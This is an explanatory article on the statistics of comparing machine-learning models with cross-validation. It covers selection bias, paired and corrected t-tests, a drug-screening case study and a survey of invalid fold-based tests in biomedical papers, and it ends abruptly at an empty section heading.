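# Why the highest average cross-validated score does not show which machine-learned model is best

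## What a cross-validated average is, and what calling a model best claims

Cross-validation estimates how well a machine-learned model will predict examples outside its training data. A model may have memorised its training examples, so researchers keep some examples back for testing. Each example kept back is one fewer to learn from, which is a problem when data are scarce. Cross-validation eases this problem by using each example for both training and testing, in different rounds.

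Researchers also use the results to compare models, calling the one with the highest average score the best. How well the averages support that claim depends on what they estimate and what people mean by "best".

### From five scores to one

The most common version is k-fold cross-validation, which *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) describes step by step. The researcher splits the data set into k equal parts, called folds. With k = 5, the researcher first trains the model on folds 2 to 5 and scores it on fold 1, then trains a fresh copy on folds 1, 3, 4 and 5 and scores it on fold 2, and so on until each fold has been the test set once. This produces five fitted models and five scores, and the cross-validated score is the arithmetic mean of those scores.

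Suppose a data set has 100 examples, so that each fold holds 20, and two classifiers, A and B, sort the examples into classes. The score is accuracy, the percentage of test examples that a classifier labels correctly. With made-up numbers, the results might look like this:

| Fold | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 85 | 80 | +5 |
| 2 | 70 | 75 | −5 |
| 3 | 90 | 85 | +5 |
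| 4 | 65 | 65 | 0 |
| 5 | 80 | 75 | +5 |
| Average | 78 | 76 | +2 |

A publication might report only the 78 and the 76. A reader cannot tell from those two numbers that B scored higher than A on one fold, that A's accuracy varied by 25 points between folds, or that A's lead is two examples out of 100.

In *Evaluating Predictive Models of Student Success*, Gardner and Brooks (2018) use the term "naïve average" method for declaring the model with the highest average score best without running a statistical test. They call it "naïve" because the researcher assumes that the difference in scores is genuine, statistically significant, and large enough to be useful.

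The word "model" can mean a learning algorithm, which is the procedure that turns training data into a predictor, or the fitted predictor itself, which takes in an example and returns a prediction. Five separate predictors contributed to the 78. As Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) explain in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, the average estimates the learning algorithm's expected score over all the training sets of a given size that it might have received, and over its own random choices.

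In the table, each model is trained on 80 examples, not 100, so the estimate will usually be a little pessimistic. This doesn't change the ranking if it affects every model equally. Raschka gives the example of three models with accuracies of 75%, 70% and 65%, which stay in the same order if each loses ten percentage points. Random error can change the ranking, because it can raise A's score while lowering B's.

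More rounds reduce the random error. Eve and colleagues drew 200 random splits of the same simulated data and found that the average score varied as little as the score from a single split with a test set roughly 5 to 15 times larger, depending on the learning algorithm. Some error remains no matter how many splits are used, because every split reuses the same finite data set.

### Four claims in one word

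People who call A the best model usually mean that its lead in average score is not luck, would recur on new data, and is large enough to matter. In research on learning algorithms, they often also mean that A wins on most problems of the same kind. They rarely mean only that A had the higher average in this experiment.

The average does not show how much of a model's lead could be due to luck. A lead of 78 to 76 looks the same whether it comes from 100 examples or from 100,000. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a similar example, in which one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52. On a new set of 100 questions, the first model's number of correct answers would typically change by about 5, so a gap of 2 is not unusual.

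Eve and colleagues found that averaging over many splits ranked learning algorithms correctly more often than a single split did, at least where the true gap was clear. But a significance test on the scores from one run of many splits detected the gap far less often, and adding splits did not change this. So an average can rank algorithms correctly even when there are too few data to show that the ranking is correct.

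Whether A would lead B again depends on what changes in the next comparison. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, lists four sources of random variation: the choice of test examples, the choice of training examples, the algorithm's internal randomness (such as a neural network's random starting weights), and mislabelled examples. Even if A's predictor really is better than B's, the advantage may vanish when both algorithms retrain on a new sample.

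Which model is better also depends on what "better" means. Eve and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, to predict the star ratings of reviews from 3,000 training examples. BERT had a slightly higher mean score, but XLM-RoBERTa scored higher in roughly 70% to 85% of single-split evaluations. XLM-RoBERTa's mean was lower because its training occasionally failed badly. Someone might reasonably prefer XLM-RoBERTa if they can check the result and retrain after a failure, and BERT otherwise.

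An average helps directly with only one of these claims, the one about the size of a model's lead, because the difference between two averages estimates that size. How large a lead is large enough depends on what the model will be used for. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, points out that a gain of one percentage point means a good deal at 95% accuracy, where it removes one error in five. At 75% accuracy, the same gain removes one error in 25.

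An average score from one data set is no evidence about whether a model is best on most problems. An average over many data sets is some evidence, but a big win on one data set can outweigh small losses on all the others. Averaging across data sets also makes sense only if a point means the same thing on each of them.

An average alone therefore gives an estimate but does not show how far off it may be. *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) argues that claims often go beyond the evidence even when researchers apply suitable tests.

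### Three questions and their sample sizes

What would count as enough evidence depends on which comparison is at stake. Williams, building on Dietterich's taxonomy, separates three.

| Question | What varies by chance | What counts as the sample size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which predictor is better on one task? | Test examples | Independent test examples |
| Which learning algorithm is better on one task? | Training sets, and also test examples | Independent training sets |
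| Which learning algorithm is better across many tasks? | Tasks | Data sets |

Dietterich illustrates the choice between predictors with a company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells. The company trains a classifier once, builds it into the instrument and ships it, so only that classifier's accuracy matters. A junk-mail filter, by contrast, keeps relearning from the messages each user flags, so its maker has to choose a learning algorithm that will do well on training data nobody has seen yet.

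More test examples help answer the predictor question, provided they are independent. In Williams's example, classifiers judge whether a given mouse in a cage is observable in each second of video. The test set has 20,343 examples, but they come from only 176 combinations of a mouse and a two-minute snippet, and neighbouring seconds within a snippet look much alike. Williams therefore averaged the scores within each combination and set the sample size at 176. If the seconds within a snippet were identical, counting them all would make the result look about eleven times more precise than it is.

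A huge test set is not enough to answer the algorithm question. It can measure two predictors very precisely, but both still come from one training set, and a different training set might have reversed their order. Ideally, researchers would use several separate training sets, but few have enough data. Cross-validation is an imperfect substitute because its training sets overlap. In the five-fold example, any two share three quarters of their examples, so the five are not independent.

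Many people who cross-validate actually want a predictor. Dietterich notes that with a small data set and no separate test data, nobody can answer the predictor question directly. Some researchers instead answer the algorithm question and use the predictor from the algorithm that usually does better. This assumes that the gap between the algorithms changes only slowly as the training set grows from the size used in cross-validation to the full data set.

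For a claim about how a classifier will perform on new problems, the sample size is the number of data sets it was tested on. In *Time for a Change*, Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016) ran ten rounds of ten-fold cross-validation on each of 54 data sets, which gave 5,400 scores per classifier but a sample size of 54.

Which model is better can also differ from one question to the next. Williams compares a graph neural network with a large language model at spotting which of two sentences mixes two languages naturally, for eleven language pairs. On Turkish–English, only the language model was right 64 times and only the graph network 30 times, a clear result. On Danish–English, the graph network led by 198 to 159. The graph network was ahead on four of the eleven pairs, a split too even to show which method would win on a twelfth.

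### Standard errors, pairing and significance

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the quantity it estimates, due to chance in sampling. For an accuracy p measured on N independent examples, it is √(p(1 − p)/N). Wang applies this formula to HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. If a model solves half of them, its accuracy has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If we compare two such models as if each had been tested on a separate set of problems, both scores contribute sampling error, so the gap must reach about 11 points to pass the usual significance test.

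But the models normally face the same problems, so a paired comparison averages the differences between the two models' scores on each problem. On HumanEval, pairing reduces the necessary gap to about 8 points.

To see why it works, suppose two models predict the length of four journeys. The table shows how many minutes each model was off on each journey (the numbers are again made up).

| Journey | A's error | B's error | B minus A |
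| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 18 | 2 |
| Average | 8 | 9.5 | 1.5 |

The errors range from 2 to 18 minutes because some journeys are much harder to predict than others. Journey 4 is hard for both models, for example, but the two models' errors on the same journey differ by only 1 to 2 minutes. The average difference is 1.5 minutes, with a standard error of about 0.3. If we treated the two columns as unrelated samples, the standard error would be about 4.6 minutes and the difference would look like noise.

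Williams expresses this as a formula in which a model's error on an example is the sum of an overall mean μ, an effect α of the model, an effect β of the example's difficulty, and leftover noise ε. Subtracting B's error from A's on the same example cancels μ and β, leaving the difference between the two models' effects plus noise.

The benefit of pairing depends on how similarly the models fail. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six language models on 1,497 shared questions. Pairing cut the standard error of a difference only from about 1.6 points to 1.3, and 5 of the 15 possible model pairs passed the test with or without it.

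The test usually produces a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one under a specified statistical model (following the informal definition in Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016, *ASA Statement on Statistical Significance and P-Values*). Here, the statistical model includes the assumption that the two machine-learned models are equally good. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant when p is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the two models are equally good. Benavoli and colleagues obtained p = 0.622 on one of their data sets, and they warn against reading this as a 62.2% chance that the two classifiers perform the same.

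A false positive, or Type I error, is the conclusion that two models differ when they do not. At the 0.05 level, a sound test makes this mistake in about one of every 20 comparisons between equally good models. The risk grows with the number of comparisons. Four models make six pairs, and the chance of at least one false positive would be 26% if the six tests were independent. In Mandujano Reyes's simulation it was 19%. The naïve average method does not control this error rate, because it always picks a winner between two equally good models unless their average scores tie exactly.

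Statistical significance does not show whether a difference matters in practice. On a hepatitis data set, Benavoli and colleagues compared two related classifiers using 15 fold-by-fold differences in accuracy and got p = 0.077. With all 100 differences, p fell to 0.048, which counts as significant, although nearly all the differences were smaller than one percentage point. Conversely, Wasserstein and Lazar note that a large effect can produce an unimpressive p-value when the sample is small.

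One way to account for the size of a difference is to choose in advance a range of differences too small to matter, called a region of practical equivalence, and calculate the probability that the true difference lies inside it. Williams did this for the mouse videos and found a 66% probability that logistic regression and a small neural network were practically equivalent, a 33% probability that logistic regression was better by enough to matter, and about a 1% probability that the network was. Williams had required 95% before drawing any conclusion, so the comparison stayed undecided. For such cases, *A Set of Rules for Model Validation* (2025) recommends taking whichever of the similarly performing models is most convenient.

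Even a decisive result depends on the score used. In the same experiment, logistic regression beat a support vector machine, another standard classifier, with a p-value of about 4 in 100 billion. The score rewarded well-calibrated probabilities, which support vector machines are known not to produce. After Williams rescaled the outputs of all the classifiers to correct for this, the data no longer showed which of the two was better.

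## One data set, many splits: choosing a neural network for a drug screen

When researchers compare models on one data set, the random split into folds can determine which model scores highest. Shen, Welch and Hughes-Oliver measured this effect in *Efficient, Adaptive Cross-Validation for Tuning and Comparing Models* (2011) by running ten-fold cross-validation 100 times on the same molecules, with a new random split each time. Their neural networks are tiny by today's standards, but drug researchers still work with data sets of this size and face the same problem.

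### Nine networks and 100 splits

The data came from AID362, an experiment in PubChem, a public database of chemical experiments. A laboratory tested whether 4,275 molecules bind to a particular protein, and 60 were active. Computing a molecule's chemical properties costs much less than testing it, so a model that predicts activity from those properties can help chemists choose which molecules in a much larger library to test.

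Accuracy is a poor score for this task, because a model that labels every molecule inactive is right 98.6% of the time. Shen and colleagues instead used h300, the number of active molecules, or "hits", among the 300 with the highest predicted probability of being active. Choosing 300 molecules at random would produce about 4 hits.

Sometimes several molecules tie for the last places. If a + b molecules tie for the last a places, the formula is

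h300 = h(300−a) + h(tie) × a/(a + b)

where h(300−a) is the number of hits ranked above the tie and h(tie) is the number of active molecules in it. For example, suppose there are 25 hits in the first 297 places, and eight molecules, two of them active, tie for the last three. Then h300 is 25 + 2 × 3/8 = 25.75, the number of hits to expect from filling the last places at random.

The researchers pooled the predictions from all ten folds before ranking the molecules, so each round of cross-validation gave one h300 per model rather than ten fold scores.

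They compared nine versions of a simple network, with 5, 7 or 9 units in its hidden layer and three strengths of weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. These were the average numbers of hits over 100 splits:

| Weight decay | 5 units | 7 units | 9 units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.5 |
| 0.01 | 31.2 | 30.2 | 30.7 |
| 0.001 | 28.7 | 30.7 | 31.4 |

The strongest decay was clearly too strong. The other six averages lie within 2.7 hits of each other, a small range compared with how much a single network's score varied between splits. The network with 5 units and a decay of 0.01 found 26 hits on its worst split and 37 on its best. Judging by the standard errors of the averages, a typical network's score on one split was about 2 to 3 hits from its average.

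Shen and colleagues plotted the results of five splits. On the fifth, the network with 5 units and a decay of 0.001 scored highest, although it ranked sixth out of nine over all 100 splits. Someone who had run cross-validation once, with that split, would have chosen it. The researchers also noticed that the highest-scoring network on a split tended to have a score in the upper tail of its own distribution, which they attributed to selection bias.

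Shen and colleagues kept adding splits and dropped a network once a statistical test showed it to be worse than the leader. They dropped the three networks with strong decay after two splits, and the winner of the fifth split after five. After 100 splits, the test still could not separate the top two, at 31.4 and 31.2 hits. Since a gap that small hardly matters, they also tried stopping once no rival was likely to beat the leader by a worthwhile margin. With that margin set at two hits, they could stop after nine splits.

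Changing the kind of model made more difference than fine-tuning the good networks. A nearest-neighbour model, which judges a molecule by the most similar molecules in the training data, used a different set of chemical properties and averaged 37.7 hits over five splits.

Hughes-Oliver later helped write guidelines for the whole field, *Practically Significant Method Comparison Protocols for Machine Learning* (Ash, Wognum and colleagues, 2025). The paper advises against comparing methods on a single split, which it likens to running a laboratory experiment once. For data sets of 500 to 100,000 molecules, it recommends five rounds of five-fold cross-validation, with a new split each round. It also notes that most benchmark studies in the field report only average scores. In a blog post, *How Good is My Model?*, a chemist recalls that choosing the model with the best performance across folds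 was "basically the standard" at the start of their PhD.

The problem persists with newer models. Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt (2026), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET*, compared eleven methods on 22 data sets about how the body handles drugs and whether the drugs are toxic. They divided the molecules into five folds in ten different ways and used five random seeds, which gave each method 250 scores on each data set. An experiment with only one fold and one seed would have produced the same overall leader as the full experiment just 37.2% of the time on the benchmark's main performance measures. With the same amount of computing, scoring all five folds with one seed reproduced the full ranking better than scoring one fold with five seeds.

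### Why the winning score is too high

Each model's score is its true performance plus a positive or negative error. Choosing the highest score favours models with positive errors, so the winner's score is too high on average even if every score was unbiased before the choice. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decisions in general.

The effect is easiest to see when all the models are equally good, because then the winner is just the luckiest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) proves the effect by comparing a single score with the highest of several. If each model has a 90% chance of scoring below some value, the chance that ten independent models all score below it is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35%. The highest of the ten scores therefore has about a 65% chance of being at least that value, compared with 10% for a single score.

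The excess grows with the number of models. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the gap between the highest and lowest scores averages 3.078 standard errors for ten models and 5.015 for 100, according to *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*. Because the distribution is symmetric, the top score exceeds the true value by half that gap on average, or 1.54 standard errors for ten models and 2.51 for 100.

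Suppose each model has a true accuracy of 0.80, and we test it on 500 examples. The standard error of each score is √(0.80 × 0.20/500), or about 0.018. The best of ten scores will be too high by about 0.028 on average, and the best of 100 by about 0.045, so a researcher who tried 100 equally good models would typically report an accuracy of about 0.845 instead of 0.80.

The excess shrinks when some models really are better than others. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options whose true values were evenly spaced, and published revised figures in a *Correction to* their paper (2007):

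| Gap between neighbouring true values, in standard errors | Average excess of the winner's score, in standard errors | Chance of choosing the best option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |

All these figures assume independent errors, but researchers normally score their models on the same examples. If the test set happens to contain many easy examples, every model's score goes up, which doesn't help any model overtake another. For two equally good options with errors Z₁ and Z₂, *Valuing Winners* (2026) gives the larger error as (Z₁ + Z₂ + |Z₁ − Z₂|)/2. Each error averages zero, so the winning score exceeds its true value on average by half the average size of Z₁ − Z₂, and any error the two scores share cancels out of that difference.

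The same holds for more than two models. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves that adding the same amount to every model's score leaves the bias from selection unchanged. If the errors are normal and those of every pair of models have correlation ρ, this bias is √(1 − ρ) times as large as with independent errors. A correlation of 0.75 therefore halves it, from 0.028 to 0.014 for ten models in the accuracy example. The winner's score still includes the shared error, which may be positive or negative, but choosing the winner does not bias that error upwards.

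In the drug screen, five networks averaged between 30.2 and 31.4 hits, and each network's score typically varied by about 2.5 hits between splits. If the networks were equally good and their errors were independent, the top network in a single split would score almost 3 hits above its own average. The actual excess was probably smaller, because the networks' scores tended to rise and fall together in the five splits that Shen and colleagues plotted.

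### What more splits cannot fix

Averaging over 100 splits removes most of the effect of chance in how the molecules were split, but not in which 4,275 molecules were sampled. The standard error of each network's average was under 0.3 hits, but a different sample might have contained active molecules that were easier or harder to find.

The best network found about 31 of the 60 active molecules, or 52%. If it had the same chance of finding each active molecule in a new sample of 60, the number it found would typically differ from 31 by about 4, since √(60 × 0.52 × 0.48) is 3.9. This rough estimate is more than ten times the standard error over 100 splits. The difference between two networks would vary less, as in any paired comparison.

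Shen and colleagues' tests show how the choice of sample affects a comparison. In one version of their procedure, the first test treated the 60 active molecules as the sample, and two networks had to differ by more than ten hits to count as different. In another version, the splits were the sample, and 70 splits were enough to eliminate networks that averaged only 0.7 hits below the leader over all 100 splits. The second test seems far more precise, even though it used no additional molecules. A gap of 0.7 hits may be real for this data set but absent in another.

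Fredsgaard and colleagues acknowledge that the variation between their ten partitions does not measure uncertainty about new compounds. Other researchers have treated repeats as if they were new evidence. *On Improving Graph Neural Networks for QSAR by Pre-training on Extended-Connectivity Fingerprints* (2026) reports five-fold cross-validation repeated 200 times on each data set and uses a statistical test that assumes the repeats are independent. Under that assumption, the standard error is about 14 times smaller with 200 repeats than with one, and it would be about 141 times smaller with 20,000. Researchers could then make almost any difference statistically significant by running more repeats.

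More splits also cannot remove all of the upward bias in the winning model's score. They reduce the part that comes from a lucky split, but a model that happens to suit this particular set of molecules will keep its advantage in every repeat.

### Overlapping training sets and other suspects

In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight ninths of their examples, but this overlap does not make the average score too high. Each fold's score comes from examples that the model did not train on, so it is a fair estimate for a model trained on that much data. The average of ten fair estimates is also fair, however strongly they are correlated.

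What overlap mainly affects is the variance. If each of k fold scores has variance σ², and each pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ²/k × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Treating the folds as independent leaves out the term in square brackets. With ten folds and a correlation of only 0.1, the true variance is 1.9 times the variance calculated without that term. Ash and colleagues warn that this leads to too many false positives, which matters most for tests on fold scores.

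If anything, the average is slightly too low, because each network in the drug screen learned from about 54 active molecules instead of 60. When a cross-validated score turns out to be too high, the usual causes are selection, leakage, or a change in the population.

Leakage means that the model had information during training that it would not have in real use. Shen and colleagues mention "twins", pairs of very similar molecules. If one twin is in the training data, the model can easily predict the other. *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (Huang, Knight and Naprienko, 2025) reports 323 pairs of similar active molecules split between the training and validation sets for a single protein. Leakage can also change the ranking of models, because some benefit from it more than others. Chemistry World's *Benchmark flaws may be distorting AI drug-discovery leaderboards* describes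 an audit of 51 data sets, which found flaws, including leakage, that can change which algorithms appear to work best.

Fredsgaard and colleagues grouped similar molecules into clusters and kept each cluster within one fold, to avoid testing a model on near-copies of the molecules it was trained on. Information also leaks from the test data when researchers use the whole data set to select the most promising input variables and only then split it into folds. *A Set of Rules for Model Validation* calls this a widespread bad practice. Repeating the selection inside each training set prevents this leak.

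A change in the population of molecules is harder to fix. Random folds estimate how well a model will do on molecules like those already tested, but chemists often want predictions for new families of molecules. Ash and colleagues suggest choosing the split to match the intended use, for example by separating molecules according to structure or date. Ordinary cross-validation is unsuitable for splits by date because it would train some models on later molecules and test them on earlier ones. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) therefore recommends procedures that preserve chronological order.

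### Choosing on some data, scoring on the rest

We can avoid selection bias by choosing the model with one set of data and scoring it with another. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains why this works. Suppose we have two independent, unbiased estimates of each model's performance. If we choose the model with the highest first estimate and report its second, any luck that raised the first estimate doesn't affect the score we report.

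The simplest way to do this is to set aside a test set before any tuning begins, then use it once on the chosen model. This leaves less data for building the model, and drug screens rarely have data to spare. Holding out a fifth of the AID362 molecules would leave 48 active ones for building the model and 12 for testing it. If the model has a 50% chance of finding each active molecule, the share it finds among those 12 has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, compared with about 6 points for all 60. The reported score would be free of selection bias but very imprecise.

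Nested cross-validation avoids giving up any molecules permanently. For the nine networks, it would work like this:

1. Set aside one of ten outer folds.
2. Run a separate ten-fold cross-validation on the other nine tenths of the data, and choose the network with the best score.
3. Retrain that network on the whole nine tenths, and use it to make predictions for the fold set aside.
4. Repeat for each of the other outer folds, then calculate h300 from the pooled predictions.

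The result estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the tuning. The tuning may choose different networks in different outer folds, so the score doesn't measure the performance of any one of the nine. To get a network to use, the researcher would run the tuning step once more on all the data.

Nested cross-validation trains the networks in its inner rounds on only 81% of the molecules, which makes the choice between them less reliable. It also takes much more computing, with 910 rounds of training for the nine networks instead of the 90 in one ordinary cross-validation. Fredsgaard and colleagues trained 1,826,000 models from scratch for their comparison.

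Even without selection bias, the score can be lower than what the best candidate could achieve. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) shows that the highest observed score tends to overestimate the true value of the best option. The cross-validated estimate tends to underestimate it because the option chosen on one part of the data is not always the best one. Van Hasselt also found that no number of folds is best in every situation.

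Researchers disagree about whether full nested cross-validation is worth the extra computation. Ash and colleagues call it unnecessary if there are already 25 outer scores, and recommend tuning on a single validation split within each training set. This still keeps the test data out of the tuning, so it does not reintroduce selection bias. But Fredsgaard and colleagues found that one inner split usually led to different settings than five inner folds did. On a typical data set, the two agreed 19% of the time for LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, and 18% of the time for a neural network.

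They add that the settings chosen on one split scored worse across all five inner folds. That comparison favors the five-fold method, which picks whichever settings score best across those same folds, and it doesn't show how much worse the single-split settings would do on new molecules. Choosing settings on one split probably still gives an unbiased score, but it may be unfair to methods that need careful tuning.

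A test set is also no longer untouched once people use it to choose between models. Ash and colleagues say that researchers should ideally use a test set only once, but acknowledge that the field keeps reusing the same ones because new data are expensive. Blind challenges, in which the organisers keep the answers secret until the entries are in, prevent entrants from tuning on the answers. But the winner is still chosen for its high score, so that score will again tend to be too high. *Peak Performance or Just Noise?*, a 2026 blog post about such challenges in drug discovery, notes that the margins between the top entries are often smaller than the noise in the data.

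## Fold scores treated as independent measurements in biomedical studies

A paired t-test on the fold scores is an obvious way to add a measure of uncertainty to a cross-validated average. The researcher subtracts one model's score from the other's on each fold, then divides the average difference by its standard error to get t. The further t is from zero, the smaller the p-value.

In the made-up comparison of classifiers A and B, the differences on the five folds were +5, −5, +5, 0 and +5 points. Their average is 2 and their sample variance, s², is 20. If the J = 5 differences were independent, the variance of their average would be s²/J = 4. The standard error would be 2 points, which would give t = 1 and a p-value of 0.37.

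This calculation makes the standard error too small because it treats the folds of one data set as separate experiments. It would be sound if each difference came from a separate experiment on new data.

### How 210 papers tested their models

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, measured how common this mistake is. They searched the biomedical database PubMed for articles from June 2020 to June 2025 that mentioned cross-validation together with a term such as "outperform" or "benchmark". They included only journals whose impact factor, which measures how often their recent articles are cited, was at least 15, because such journals tend to have the strictest peer review.

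| Stage of the search | Papers left |
| --- | --- |
| Matched the search terms | 2,400 |
| Compared the performance of models | 1,875 |
| Clearly reported a test or confidence interval for the comparison | 867 |
| Clearly based it on the folds | 265 |
| Reported a test that the researchers could check for this mistake | 210 |
| Used a test that assumes independent folds | 204 |

A language model screened the papers first. It agreed with human readers on whether a paper reported a test or interval for the comparison in only 39 of 50 cases, mostly because it accepted too many papers. The researchers therefore read all 1,197 papers it had accepted and kept 867.

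The 204 papers make up 97% of the final 210. Most used the paired t-test or a Wilcoxon test, which uses the ranks of values instead of the values themselves. Only six papers used a test that allows for dependence between folds. The share of invalid tests had no detectable link with the year, the field, the journal's impact factor, the strictness of its policies, or whether the authors shared their data and code. Zeng and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly don't know about the problem, and admit they made the same mistake in their earlier work.

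The 97% applies only to papers that were clear enough to check, about one in nine of the 1,875 that compared models. A more common failing, found in 54% of the 1,875, was not clearly reporting a test or a confidence interval. Some of these papers relied on the scores alone.

Machine-learning researchers who develop new algorithms mostly skip the test too, according to Zeng and colleagues. Williams reviewed five papers for a leading conference and thought only one compared models satisfactorily.

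A finding can be true even if the test used to support it was invalid. The average difference is still a fair estimate, and a large difference may remain significant under a stricter test. Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend reassessing earlier findings, not dismissing them.

### Why the standard error is too small

The training sets in 10-fold cross-validation overlap heavily, so examples that happen to suit model A tend to help it on most of the folds. Each test fold also serves as training data in the other nine rounds. In *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, O'Connell and Speiser (2026) base their analysis on the two ways each example affects the average, through its own score and through the models it helps to train.

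As a result, the ten differences tend to be too high together or too low together. The earlier formula for the variance of an average of correlated scores applies to these differences too. For J differences with variance σ² and correlation ρ, it can be rearranged as

σ² × [(1 − ρ)/J + ρ]

The first term in the brackets shrinks as J grows, but the second does not. The sample variance s² measures only how much the differences vary around their own average, so its expected value is σ²(1 − ρ). Dividing s² by J therefore estimates only the first term.

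With ten folds and a correlation of 0.1, the first term is 0.09 and the second is 0.10, so the ordinary t-test leaves out more than half of the variance. If the differences are normally distributed, the false-positive rate is about 15% instead of 5%. With 30 repeats of 10-fold cross-validation, J is 300 and the first term falls to 0.003. If the correlation between every pair is still 0.1, the false-positive rate is about 74%.

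Zeng and colleagues got similar false positive rates in simulations with real data. They drew a sample from a large data set, made two copies of the sample, and shuffled the labels of, say, 10% of the examples independently in each copy. They then cross-validated the same algorithm on both copies, scoring every prediction against the original labels. Because both copies had the same amount of noise, the two models were equally good on average, and any significant difference was a false positive.

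They usually repeated this on 100 non-overlapping samples in each of 420 scenarios, which varied in sample size, noise level and tuning method. The data were handwritten digits, brain scans, forest maps and metabolic pathways.

The paired t-test and the Wilcoxon test had an average false-positive rate of about 19% with one run of 10-fold cross-validation and 77% with 30 runs. The rate approached 100% as the researchers added more runs, because extra runs only measure more precisely which model happens to score higher on that sample.

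Some papers used the scores on individual examples instead of fold averages, so 1,000 examples gave 1,000 differences instead of ten. On the metabolic data, this raised the false-positive rate for a single run from 24% to 38%, probably because scores in the same fold have even more in common, since the same fitted model makes all the predictions.

DeLong's test, a popular method for comparing two classifiers, also uses individual examples, and it had a false-positive rate of 21% on the forest data. O'Connell and Speiser point out that its formula treats the fitted model as fixed and covers only the uncertainty from the examples used for scoring.

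### Correcting the t-test

Statistical remedies appeared soon after the warnings. In 1998, Dietterich proposed the 5×2 test, which uses five repeats of two-fold cross-validation. In each repeat, the researcher splits the data into halves, trains both models on one half and tests them on the other, then swaps the halves. The two training sets in a repeat share no examples.

Each repeat gives two differences, D₁ and D₂, and a variance estimate (D₁ − D₂)²/2. The test divides the first repeat's D₁ by the square root of the average of the five variance estimates. Because it uses only one of the ten differences to measure how far apart the models are, it will miss many real differences. Alpaydin published a version in 1999 that uses all ten.

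Nadeau and Bengio (1999) instead kept the usual average and enlarged its standard error, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*. Their correction replaces s²/J with

s² × (1/J + n_test/n_train)

where n_test and n_train are the numbers of examples in each test set and training set. The reason for the extra term follows from the formula for correlated differences. Since s² estimates σ²(1 − ρ), the full variance of the average is s² × [1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)]. The correction assumes that ρ equals the share of the data in the test set. In 10-fold cross-validation that share is 0.1, so ρ/(1 − ρ) is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, which is also n_test/n_train.

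For classifiers A and B, each fold had 20 test examples and 80 training examples. The corrected variance is 20 × (1/5 + 20/80) = 9, so the standard error is 3 points instead of 2, and t falls from 1 to 0.67.

The correction matters more when researchers repeat the cross-validation. With ten repeats of 10-fold cross-validation, J is 100, and the correction raises the factor multiplying s² from 0.01 to about 0.121. This makes the standard error about 3.5 times larger, and so t about 3.5 times smaller. The factor never falls below one ninth, however many repeats the researcher adds.

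The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, has an example in which this changes the conclusion. Its developers simulated two crescent-shaped classes of 50 points each and trained support vector machines with four kernels. The kernel determines what shapes the boundary between the classes can take. They scored each model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

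These were the averages over ten repeats of 10-fold cross-validation:

| Kernel | Average AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Radial basis function (RBF) | 0.940 |
| Linear | 0.930 |
| Polynomial, degree 3 | 0.904 |
| Polynomial, degree 2 | 0.685 |

The RBF kernel leads the linear one by 0.010. Working back from the published t-values, the 100 differences between these two kernels have a standard deviation of about 0.038. The two versions of the test then compare as follows:

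| | Ordinary t-test | Corrected t-test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factor multiplying s² | 0.01 | 0.121 |
| Standard error | 0.0038 | 0.0133 |
| t | 2.611 | 0.750 |
| p-value | 0.005 | 0.227 |

The RBF kernel looks clearly better under the ordinary test, but the corrected test provides no good evidence that it is. The corrected 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.016 to 0.036, so the data are compatible with a small advantage for the linear kernel or a larger one for the RBF kernel. When the developers compared all four kernels and adjusted for the six comparisons, only the degree-2 polynomial differed significantly from the others.

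The p-values in the table are one-sided, because the developers tested only whether the leading kernel was better. A two-sided test would be more appropriate, since they had already seen which kernel was leading. It would double both p-values but would not change either conclusion.

If the average difference and the standard deviation stayed the same over 1,000 repeats, the ordinary t would reach about 26, while the corrected t would rise only to 0.78.

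The correction is needed because the difference between two models' scores on one fold is correlated with the differences on other folds. The developers instead attribute the problem to testing all the models on the same folds, which makes their scores rise and fall together. The correlation between the RBF and linear kernels' scores is 0.88, but a paired test already accounts for that correlation and benefits from it.

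The developers chose ten repeats of 10-fold cross-validation based on Bouckaert and Frank (2004), which compared the replicability of tests, meaning how consistent their results are when a researcher splits the same data differently. According to scikit-learn, the corrected test with this design had the highest replicability while keeping both false positives and missed differences low.

Some researchers misapply the correction by averaging the scores from the ten folds within each repeat and then putting those averages into the corrected test. Each average uses the whole data set, so the averages are more strongly correlated than the formula assumes. Zeng and colleagues found that this mistake produces many false positives.

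### Assuming the correlation or estimating it

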